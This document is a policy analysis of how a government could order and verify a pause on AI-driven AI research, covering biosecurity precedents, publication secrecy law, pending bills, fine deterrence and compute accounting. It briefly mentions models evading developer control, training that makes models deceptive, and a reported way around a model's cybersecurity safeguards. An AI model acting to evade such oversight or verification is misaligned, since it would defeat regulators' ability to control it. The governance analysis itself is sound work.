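The US government faced a similar problem in October 2014, when it paused new federal funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger abilities. The pause covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air. The government asked researchers who already had grants, or who used private money, to stop voluntarily. Ordinary testing of natural viruses could continue unless it was likely to have the same effect.

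The rule therefore depended on an experiment's expected result, regardless of its purpose, and it immediately applied to research meant to protect people. MERS does not normally make mice ill, so scientists were adapting the virus to infect them and test treatments. The pause forbade this work because it would make the virus more harmful to a mammal.

The order allowed exceptions for research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the work, first identified 18 affected projects. By December 2014, about two months into the pause, it had released seven of them, mostly on MERS. Later accounts put the total at 21 projects, with ten released, which also leaves 11 stopped.

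The pause was to last until the government adopted a policy for funding such research, which took just over three years. An advisory board made its recommendations in 2016, after meetings and a contractor's analysis of the risks and benefits. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a system for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. The new system excluded surveillance and vaccine development from its definition of the most dangerous work, so it partly returned to judging research by its purpose.

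One project also shows how a test based on results can fail. In 2016 NIH decided that a plan by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance to work with a laboratory in Wuhan on combining parts of bat coronaviruses fell outside the pause, on the condition that the researchers stop and report if a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In a 2021 letter to Congress, NIH wrote that mice infected with one combined virus had become sicker than those infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth disputed that, pointing to a report it had submitted in 2018. NIH also wrote that the viruses in the experiments were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have become it. Whoever was right about the reporting, NIH depended on EcoHealth to notice and report the result, and the dispute came years later.

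The precedent is encouraging in that officials sorted the urgent cases from the rest within a few months. But they had about 20 projects to consider, each with a written proposal already on file. A single AI developer may start more experiments than that in an hour. NIH also controlled the projects' funding, whereas AI developers pay for their own research.

### Combining a quota with registered plans

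A government could limit the damage from a poorly drawn boundary by capping how much exempt research each developer may do. A cap would not be enough alone, because it would prevent a developer from training a large model under the exemption but still allow many small experiments on new methods. If a laboratory with 10,000 H100 equivalents could use 5% of them for safety, it would have 500 chips. Running at half their rated speed, these would perform about 6.5 × 10²³ operations a month. Around half the pretraining advances that Barnett studied needed no more than about 10²¹ operations, so the monthly allowance would cover some 650 research projects of that size.

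Registered plans would address the small experiments. Scher lists registering and reviewing research plans among the possible ways to verify restrictions. Medical researchers already register trials in advance, which makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. A safety team's plan could state the failure it hoped to correct, the models and methods it would use, the computing power it needed and the capability tests it would run before and after. The team would have to file an amendment before changing the plan. An experiment that matched no plan would be a violation, however the team described it.

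The requirements could vary with the risk, so that reviewers spent their time where the overlap was largest.

| Work | How it could raise capability | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model parameters and research clusters | Barely at all | Exempt without a quota |
| Interpretability and evaluation of existing models | Reusable ideas and practice tasks | Register the plan and count it against the quota |
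| Training an existing model to behave better | New skills | The same, with capability tests before and after |
| Agents that devise and test alignment methods | Methods that also work for capability research | Approve each project and lock the agents' objective |

Even then, review could become a bottleneck. If a company had 200 safety researchers working in teams of four, and each team started a project every three months, the company would file 200 plans a year. If a careful review took 40 hours, those plans would require about five full-time reviewers. If agents allowed every team to run ten projects at once, the company's plans would require nearly 50.

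A regulator could base the size of each developer's quota on what it spent on safety before the order, which would prevent a sudden relabelling of other work as safety research. But this would also prevent a real expansion of safety research, which is one of the main reasons to pause, and would give the smallest quotas to the developers that had neglected safety most. A larger quota for everyone would avoid this trade-off if the additional share went only to projects that outside researchers had also reviewed.

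Developers would still end the pause with whatever they had learned from their exempt projects. The order could delay the use of a new safety method in the next model by barring developers from training a successor with it until a reviewer had checked the method's effect on capability.

### Who draws the boundary

Amodei accepts that the boundary between safety and capability research is sometimes unclear. According to Tech Trenches, he suggests in his November essay that an evaluator could judge whether a project is safety or capability research. Embedded evaluators are well placed to do this. They are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, so they could talk to the researchers and follow a project as it changed. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and wants them to examine how a company trains its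 models as well as the finished products.

Anthropic had begun to build such a system by October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access, and that Anthropic was also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It said evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

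These evaluators might not see enough to decide difficult cases. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the commitment to employee-like access has not been fully kept in practice because developers have intellectual property to protect. A new training method is among the secrets a company would most want to keep, but an evaluator would have to understand it to judge whether an alignment project was really capability research. The company can withhold the details under a voluntary arrangement, whereas a mandatory order could make access a condition of the exemption, so that a project the evaluators could not examine would have to stop.

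The order would also need a default for projects that evaluators could not classify. Stopping them all would block some of the most promising alignment work, since methods that change how a model thinks are the most likely to affect both its safety and its abilities. But if the default were to allow them, developers would have a reason to make their plans hard to classify. A compromise would let these projects proceed on small, older models and require a second review before anyone tried the method on a frontier model. Researchers could not properly test some methods this way, because the failures they are meant to correct appear only in the most capable models.

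## Could publication of AI-generated advances be restricted?

A government could try to delay the publication of new AI methods during a pause, to stop a paused developer's discoveries from speeding up everyone else. If a laboratory's research agents found a way to train models with half the computing power just before the order, publishing it would let every unpaused competitor train as if its cluster were twice the size. In the United States, a direct ban on publication would probably be hard to defend in court, so conditions that developers accept in return for a licence or funding look more promising.

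AI systems have already made discoveries of this kind. Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, had made an important calculation in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the training by about 1%. During a pause, human researchers, exempt safety projects and customers using existing models would continue to produce new methods.

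### How methods spread

| Route | What others gain | Would a publication rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and talks | The idea and the test results | Yes |
| Public code | A working version | Yes, if the rule includes code |
| Open-weight models | A trained model, often with a report on how it was made | The report, but not the model itself |
| Commercial products | Evidence that something is possible, and answers to train on | No |
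| Staff moves | Methods and failed attempts, from memory | Only if the rule includes private disclosure |
| Theft | Whatever the thief can copy | No |

Competitors can learn a lot from commercial products. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. A ban on papers by OpenAI would therefore not have stopped the Chinese company DeepSeek from releasing its own reasoning model, R1, four months later and publishing the method.

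A researcher who changes jobs can explain a method to new colleagues in an afternoon. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore prohibits teaching, funding and supervising banned research as well as publishing it. They also cite American export law, which treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. That rule could cover some new hires, but not an American who moves between American companies.

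Restricting publication would do little good if foreign intelligence services could steal the unpublished research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that developers probably neglect the security of algorithmic secrets even more than that of model parameters. The parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, whereas a valuable training method might fit in a short email.

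### What developers already keep secret

The leading companies already withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) left out the model's size, design, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Companies also protect evidence about why their research is speeding up, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report in November 2026 show.

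A publication rule would therefore change less at the leading companies than at universities and developers of open-weight models, which publish much more. It would still matter at the leading companies because they could decide to publish more. For example, a company that could not use a discovery during a pause might publish it to attract researchers or to set a standard that others follow.

Withholding results can work, as it did in physics. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how scientists in the United States withheld several papers on nuclear fission in 1940. One contained measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurements but got them wrong, so they turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The secrecy worked partly because of this mistake. AI researchers could more easily correct a similar one,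 since small experiments are enough to test many advances.

### Deciding what to restrict

A rule limited to AI-generated advances would be hard to apply because people and AI agents work together. A researcher might ask an agent for 30 ways to make training more stable, choose three, have another agent test them, and then notice that two work best together. Logs could record who wrote each line of code, but not whose contribution made the discovery possible. A university group using a commercial coding assistant might not even have complete logs. A company could also try to avoid the restriction by having an employee redo the final experiment and write the paper.

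The distinction between human and AI discoveries also has little to do with the harm from publishing them. A competitor can use a better training method equally well whether a person or an agent discovered it.

A rule covering all capability research would be broader than one limited to AI-generated advances, but reviewers could apply it by reading the paper. Scher and colleagues would restrict improvements to general-purpose training that greatly increase capability or reduce the computing power needed, whoever made them. They would also restrict research on better AI chips and on ways to train models outside monitored facilities. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

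Under that definition, a method that halves the cost of training a language model would clearly count, and a program that finds tumours in scans would not. A technique for saving memory in weather models would be harder to classify if it also worked for language models. The draft treaty has a technical body decide such cases and change the categories as research develops. A rule based on what the research does is clearer than one based on who made the discovery, but it affects many more people. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

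There could also be too many papers to review. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not made public. They were about mathematics, but a similar model could write as many papers about AI. If each took a reviewer 16 hours, 722 papers would take about 11,600 hours, or a month's work for 72 people. Many of the mathematical results came with proofs that a computer could check, but no program can check in the same way whether a training method is safe to publish.

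Scher suggests using automated classifiers to speed up pre-publication review. If a classifier correctly cleared 90% of the papers, seven reviewers could review the rest in a month. But authors would learn what the classifier flags, and a paper's importance may depend on one detail in an appendix.

### Secrecy law in the United States

The Atomic Energy Act is the closest precedent for restricting a whole field of research. Since 1946, information about designing or making nuclear weapons has been "born secret", meaning it is secret by default, even if a private researcher discovers it without government help. Congress loosened the system in 1954 so that companies could develop nuclear power, and officials can declassify information that no longer poses an undue risk. Mark and Scher think a similar law for AI would need clear authority from Congress, because no agency now has the power to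 classify private AI research.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is narrower. It is now the U.S. Code's chapter *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. If a government agency believes publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The inventor can claim compensation, but may face prosecution for disclosing the invention. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it.

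Agencies have used the Invention Secrecy Act against hundreds of cryptography patents, according to Scher and colleagues. It would be a weak tool for restricting publication of AI research because developers can avoid it by not applying for a patent. In 2012 the patent office asked for comments on extending secrecy to inventions that matter for economic security, the Federation of American Scientists noted, but even that extension would have covered only patent applications. The Act also has constitutional problems. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), a law review note, recommends improving how courts review secrecy orders still in force and protecting inventors who cannot bring a free-speech claim until the government lifts the order.

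The First Amendment is the main obstacle to a broader rule. American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that blocks publication rather than punishing it afterwards, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test Mark and Scher take from that case, the government must show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

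The government has met the test once, and only temporarily. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred a magazine from publishing the technical parts of an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had used only public information, but Judge Warren found that the article contained important ideas that were not public. Warren doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article, but thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get one sooner. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, whereas no specific statute had applied to the Pentagon Papers.

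Judge Warren's reasoning partly fits AI. A paper on a new training method also saves its readers from failed experiments, and a government ordering a pause would care about the delay those experiments cause. But Warren was dealing with a weapon whose effects everyone knew. Mark and Scher observed in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave the government better evidence that AI agents can be dangerous, but the government would still have to connect that danger to a particular paper.

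The case is also a weak precedent. Another newspaper published similar information while the appeal was pending, and the government dropped the case. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), so no higher court ruled on the injunction.

The dispute over encryption is closer to AI because it involved computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code, which people can read. Export rules at the time required him to get a government licence. In August 1997 a federal judge ruled that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, and an appeals panel agreed in May 1999, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The licensing scheme failed because officials had unlimited discretion,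 they did not have to decide promptly, and applicants could not appeal to a court, according to LexPlug's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*.

That victory is less secure than it sounds. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules a few months later, and the larger group never ruled.

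Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not model parameters, which mainly instruct a machine. A government could therefore find it easier to stop a developer from releasing a model than from publishing the method used to train it.

### The H5N1 papers

The 2012 dispute over bird flu research shows how a government can delay publication without a ban. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets, and had submitted their results to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 an American government advisory board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The recommendation was not legally binding, but the journals held back the papers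 while the debate continued.

The board wanted the missing details shared privately with scientists who had a legitimate need for them. Nobody had a system for deciding who qualified, and experts meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 doubted that anyone could set one up quickly. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised versions and changed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

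The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received it in April. American export rules are less useful for restricting publication because they generally exempt information that researchers intend to publish openly.

The methods eventually became public, but the second paper did not appear until about six months after the board's first recommendation. A delay that long might be enough for a short pause. But the delay depended on two journals agreeing to wait, and an AI researcher can post a paper online without a journal.

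### Conditions on funding and licences

In March 2012 the American government responded to the dispute with a policy for the research it funded. Agencies reviewed projects involving 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. They could ask researchers to remove details from a paper, or withdraw funding if the risks were too high. Similar conditions could apply to university AI research that relies on government grants or government computers. They would not affect companies that pay for their own research.

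The government could use licences to restrict what those companies publish. If a pause required permission for medium-sized training runs or exempted safety research, the government could make pre-publication review a condition of the permission or exemption. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review, and let the government take the profits from a book he had published without doing so. That agreement involved access to government secrets, though, and a court might be less willing to enforce one covering a company's own discoveries. The government also cannot use a benefit to control unrelated speech, so a condition limited to methods developed under the licence would be legally safer than one covering everything the company publishes.

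Any licensing scheme would need the protections missing in Bernstein's case. Mark and Scher list clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a requirement that the government justify each refusal. For example, a regulator might have 30 days to object to a paper, after which the developer could publish. These protections would improve the scheme's chances in court, but a court might still strike down a rule that bans papers because of their subject.

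### Costs of secrecy and confidential disclosure

Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to see how fast AI is advancing. Barnett based his estimates of the computing power behind algorithmic advances on published papers, and regulators would need similar estimates to set limits on training. If researchers stopped publishing, a limit could become outdated without anyone outside the companies noticing.

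Papers about training also contain safety findings. Mark and Scher cite research by Betley and colleagues (2025) showing that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. Other developers need to know this, but the warning helps them little unless it describes the training that caused the problem. A cautious reviewer might hold back such a paper because it describes a new training effect, even though publishing it would do little to make models more capable.

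The rule could give large developers an advantage, because they would keep their own discoveries while smaller competitors and universities lost a source of new ideas. If the rule expired when the pause ended, everyone could benefit from the delayed papers, but developers might combine many new methods in their next models and produce a sudden jump in capability. Releasing the papers gradually would reduce the jump but prolong the advantage of the companies that already had the methods.

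Confidential disclosure could solve some of these problems. Developers would report important methods to a regulator, which could adjust its training limits and warn other developers about safety problems. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries of restricted methods. A regulator could extend these channels to planned research and give approved outside scientists access to the reports. No system for such access existed during the H5N1 dispute.

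The regulator's files would then be a valuable target for thieves, because they would contain methods from every major developer. The regulator could reduce this risk by asking for details only when a summary suggested a large gain in capability, and by leaving the full records at each company for inspectors to read there. Smaller developers would have to trust the regulator to pass on safety findings that they could no longer read themselves.

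## Who could order a pause, and what penalties would bind a developer?

None of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union appears to let an official order a developer to stop internal research. They mostly regulate the models that companies sell, and research agents can run on a model that is never sold. The closest thing to a compulsory pause came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to cut off access to two Anthropic models. Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers, but most of these also apply only to released models. A pause would probably need a new statute with penalties much larger than current fines.

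### AI laws already in force

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the broadest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. It can require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

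These powers largely do not apply to research. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to its preamble, the rules for models should also not apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that a model that writes most of the code for a developer's next product is essential to that product, but this would be a novel reading. Even if that argument succeeded, the Commission's leverage over a laboratory in San Francisco would come mainly from fines and the threat of losing European customers.

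American states have concentrated on disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, groups California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 because they all focus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's law covers internal use in one respect, requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. If a company breaks the reporting rules or its own published framework, the state can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives it no power to halt the research. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

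A developer can also satisfy a disclosure law without changing much. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy "for real".

Under another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, private bodies would certify developers that met safety standards, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. A developer that lost its certificate could continue its research.

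The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and the president's anger, but no legal penalty.

### Emergency powers

A president who wanted to order a pause without Congress would have to apply an existing law beyond its intended purpose. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act deals with threats that come largely from abroad and lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. It could support a rule against foreign customers or investors, but could not easily support one restricting what American researchers do with American chips.

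The Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew periodically, lets the president give some contracts priority and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report large training runs, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A president might try to use the allocation power to move chips from research to other work. But the Act is mainly meant to increase the supply of what the country needs, so a court might well refuse to let the government use it to stop research.

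The Supreme Court has limited improvised uses of presidential power before. In 1952 it ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had launched earlier that week. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that, under the commerce secretary's letter, Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign national access, anywhere in the world, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, according to The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing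 Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*.

*Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026) explains that the directive's legal basis was the Export Administration Regulations. Governments usually apply export controls to physical goods such as advanced chips. Lutnick cited powers over civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not say why these two models needed restricting. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It said that the technique it was shown found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

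Anthropic turned both models off for every customer the same day. It said this was the only way to comply, according to NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models*. Presumably it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. Its other models stayed online. Technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday, and the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the department still had not explained the order.

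A single letter therefore took two frontier models off the market within hours, even though the developer thought the order was disproportionate. But this is weaker evidence that a government could stop research. The letter restricted who could use the models, so Anthropic's American researchers could legally have kept using Mythos 5 to help build its successor. A research pause would also be harder to verify than Anthropic's compliance, which any customer could see, because people outside a laboratory can't easily tell whether its research has stopped.

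In a statement carried by Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, has criticised officials for relying on legally doubtful powers not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company affected. It wants Congress to legislate as soon as possible.

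### What Anthropic has proposed

Two days before the order, Anthropic had published its own framework for such a law. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The government could block or delay deployments that posed catastrophic risks, including risks from "AI-accelerated AI development itself". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the scheme to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft. OpenAI had published a proposal eight days earlier in which the evaluator could not block a deployment.

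In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which summarises Politico's report, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

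The procedure has several steps:

1. An independent evaluator, whom the developer may pay, finds an imminent risk.
2. The evaluator reports it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
3. The department asks a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model.
4. The judge decides.

Under the draft bill, no federal agency or officer except the Commerce Department could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, and Commerce would have to go through a judge, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The draft would therefore probably have ruled out a shutdown like the one in June, which required only a letter.

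The reported draft would also be a poor basis for a pause. It leaves out AI-accelerated development, which Anthropic's framework listed as a risk in June. Supporters of a pause worry about danger that builds over several generations of models, and a government lawyer would struggle to show that one month's research created an imminent risk of 50 deaths. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act.

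Amodei went further in his November essay. According to Diario TI, he wants regulators to be able to block releases, training or internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, whereas the October draft would have overridden some state laws.

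A regulator with these powers could stop a developer from training a successor, or from using a finished model as a research agent. This proposal comes closer to allowing a mandatory pause than any other developer's proposal discussed here. But the regulator would have to object to a particular model, so agents running on approved models could continue doing research. To stop AI-driven research generally, the regulator would need authority from Congress to act against a kind of activity even when no single model was unacceptable.

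### Bills in Congress

| Proposal | Who could act | What they could stop | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy Department | Deployment | Until the developer has complied with the testing programme |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Homeland Security Department | Systems offered to others | After a serious incident |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Federal government | Deployment | When a model is dangerous |
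| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Release or use | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage |
| Amodei's essay (November 2026) | Regulator | Release, training or internal use | Unacceptable risk |

Despite its name, the AI Kill Switch Act would be hard to apply to internal research. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year for an operator offering them to others. It excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. That attack began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

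The older Risk Evaluation Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It would let the energy secretary demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. That access would help an official enforce a pause, but the bill's ban would apply to deployment. The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

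Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. The ban would limit what developers may build, and a court would have to decide whether automating research on weaker models counts as developing superintelligence.

Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that in late November the Kill Switch Act was still in committee and House Republicans hoped to pass Representative Jay Obernolte's frontier AI bill before Democrats took control in January. Obernolte is also a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act.

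The new Democratic majorities would make oversight easier to pass, but President Trump could still veto a pause. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put those majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so on those figures Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

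### When a fine is worth paying

A 3% fine on a company with $65 billion in annual revenue would be $1.95 billion, or about 11 days' sales. Whether that would deter the company depends on how much it could gain by continuing its research in secret. The leading American developers are so closely matched that even a short period of forbidden research could change who is ahead.

If three months of secret research keeps the company from losing 10% of its sales to a rival for a year, the research is worth $6.5 billion in revenue, or $3.25 billion in profit if half of the extra revenue is profit. The fine has to equal the gain divided by the chance of getting caught to cancel the gain on average.

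| Chance of getting caught | Average cost of a 3% fine | Fine needed to cancel the gain | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.95 billion | $3.25 billion | 5% |
| 50% | $0.98 billion | $6.5 billion | 10% |
| 25% | $0.49 billion | $13 billion | 20% |

In this example, a 3% fine would not remove the profit even if inspectors caught every violation. The 10% and the profit margin are invented, and a lead could be worth much less. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so investors may not have seen the delay as a disaster. But the price could have risen for other reasons, and a company that falls behind because its rivals cheat may fare worse than one that chooses to wait.

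Daily fines put more pressure on a company that openly refuses to stop, because the total keeps growing. The Risk Evaluation Act would charge $1 million a day for deploying a model without complying, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). The company in the example earns that in about eight minutes. The Kill Switch Act's maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day, or $1.8 billion over 90 days, which is still less than the assumed gain. If the fine started at $20 million a day and doubled every week, the total would exceed the gain during the fifth week. For secret research, the law would need to impose fines from the day the violation began, since otherwise a company would pay little for the months before anyone noticed.

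A regulator could also take away what a developer gained by breaking the law. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Everalbum, a photo app company, of deceiving users about facial recognition, and required it to delete models it had developed with their photos. Under a pause law, a regulator could likewise order a developer to delete any model it had trained illegally, and to delay its next training run so that it could not quickly rebuild the model.

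### Licences, personal liability and prison

A government can take away a licence only if the law requires one. Amodei wants safety rules to be compulsory, as they are in aviation and pharmaceuticals, and a statute could require permission to train frontier models or operate large clusters. A regulator should suspend the permission that matters for research. Stopping the company from serving customers for 11 days would cost it as much revenue as the 3% fine, but hospitals and government departments might depend on the service, and a regulator might hesitate to cut them off. Suspending the company's right to train new models would enforce the pause directly without interrupting service to those customers.

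Ordinary lawsuits would add little to the enforcement of a pause, because nobody could claim damages over a secret training run that had not yet hurt anyone. Amodei argues that companies should be liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with AI regulation. That liability would give developers a reason to be careful.

Fines also fall on shareholders, while the decision to continue may belong to a few executives. American law deals with a similar problem in accounting. Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify their companies' financial reports, and can go to prison for up to 20 years if they wilfully certify a false one. A pause law could require the heads of research and computing to certify every month that the forbidden work had stopped. If inspectors or whistleblowers could show that a certification was false, the executive who made it could not claim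 that the decision belonged to someone else.

Prison terms already apply to some of the relevant conduct. Wilful violations of American export controls carry up to 20 years, and lying to federal officials can bring up to five. The export-control penalties made Lutnick's letter a serious threat. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, Sanders has proposed a 20-year term for developing superintelligence.

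A criminal ban would need a clearer boundary than the one between safety and capability research, because prosecutors would have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. Congress could use civil fines for wrongly classified projects and reserve prison for people who conceal research, falsify records or knowingly defy a specific order to stop.

Scher estimates that an international ban backed by criminal penalties would reduce total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If 30,000 people now do this research, the equivalent of 300 to 3,000 would continue. He reasons that most people and companies obey the law, prohibited research would carry a social stigma, and investors would leave. He calls the estimate speculative and says it depends heavily on whether people believe the government will enforce the ban.

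The estimate probably does not apply to a temporary national pause. Investors have less reason to leave a field that will reopen in six months, and developers would keep their teams together. Researchers could also move to a country without the ban. A small group with many research agents could do far more work than its headcount suggests, so even if 99% fewer people were involved, a substantial secret project might continue.

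## Can computing records and hardware show that research has stopped?

Computing records and hardware checks could show that a developer is not secretly training a very large model in a known data centre. They probably could not show that it has stopped smaller experiments, which use less computing power than the measurement error. Research agents are even harder to detect, because an agent doing forbidden research uses chips much as an agent working for a customer does.

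### How compute accounting works

Compute accounting compares all the computing a cluster could have done with the uses that its owner declared and inspectors checked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at the research organisation RAND, gives the most detailed description. It focuses on agreements between rival governments, but inspectors could follow the same steps at a company under a national pause.

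Inspectors first have to locate the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start immediately if they had access to data centres, where they would count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips and a developer can spread one training run over several sites.

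Inspectors then estimate how much computing the chips could have done. They multiply the number of chips by the hours the chips ran, their top speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that top speed a job achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%.

The developer then declares what it used the chips for and hands over the code, data and resulting models. Because these are its most valuable secrets, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors examine them on a secure cluster that releases only a small amount of information, such as whether each job passed.

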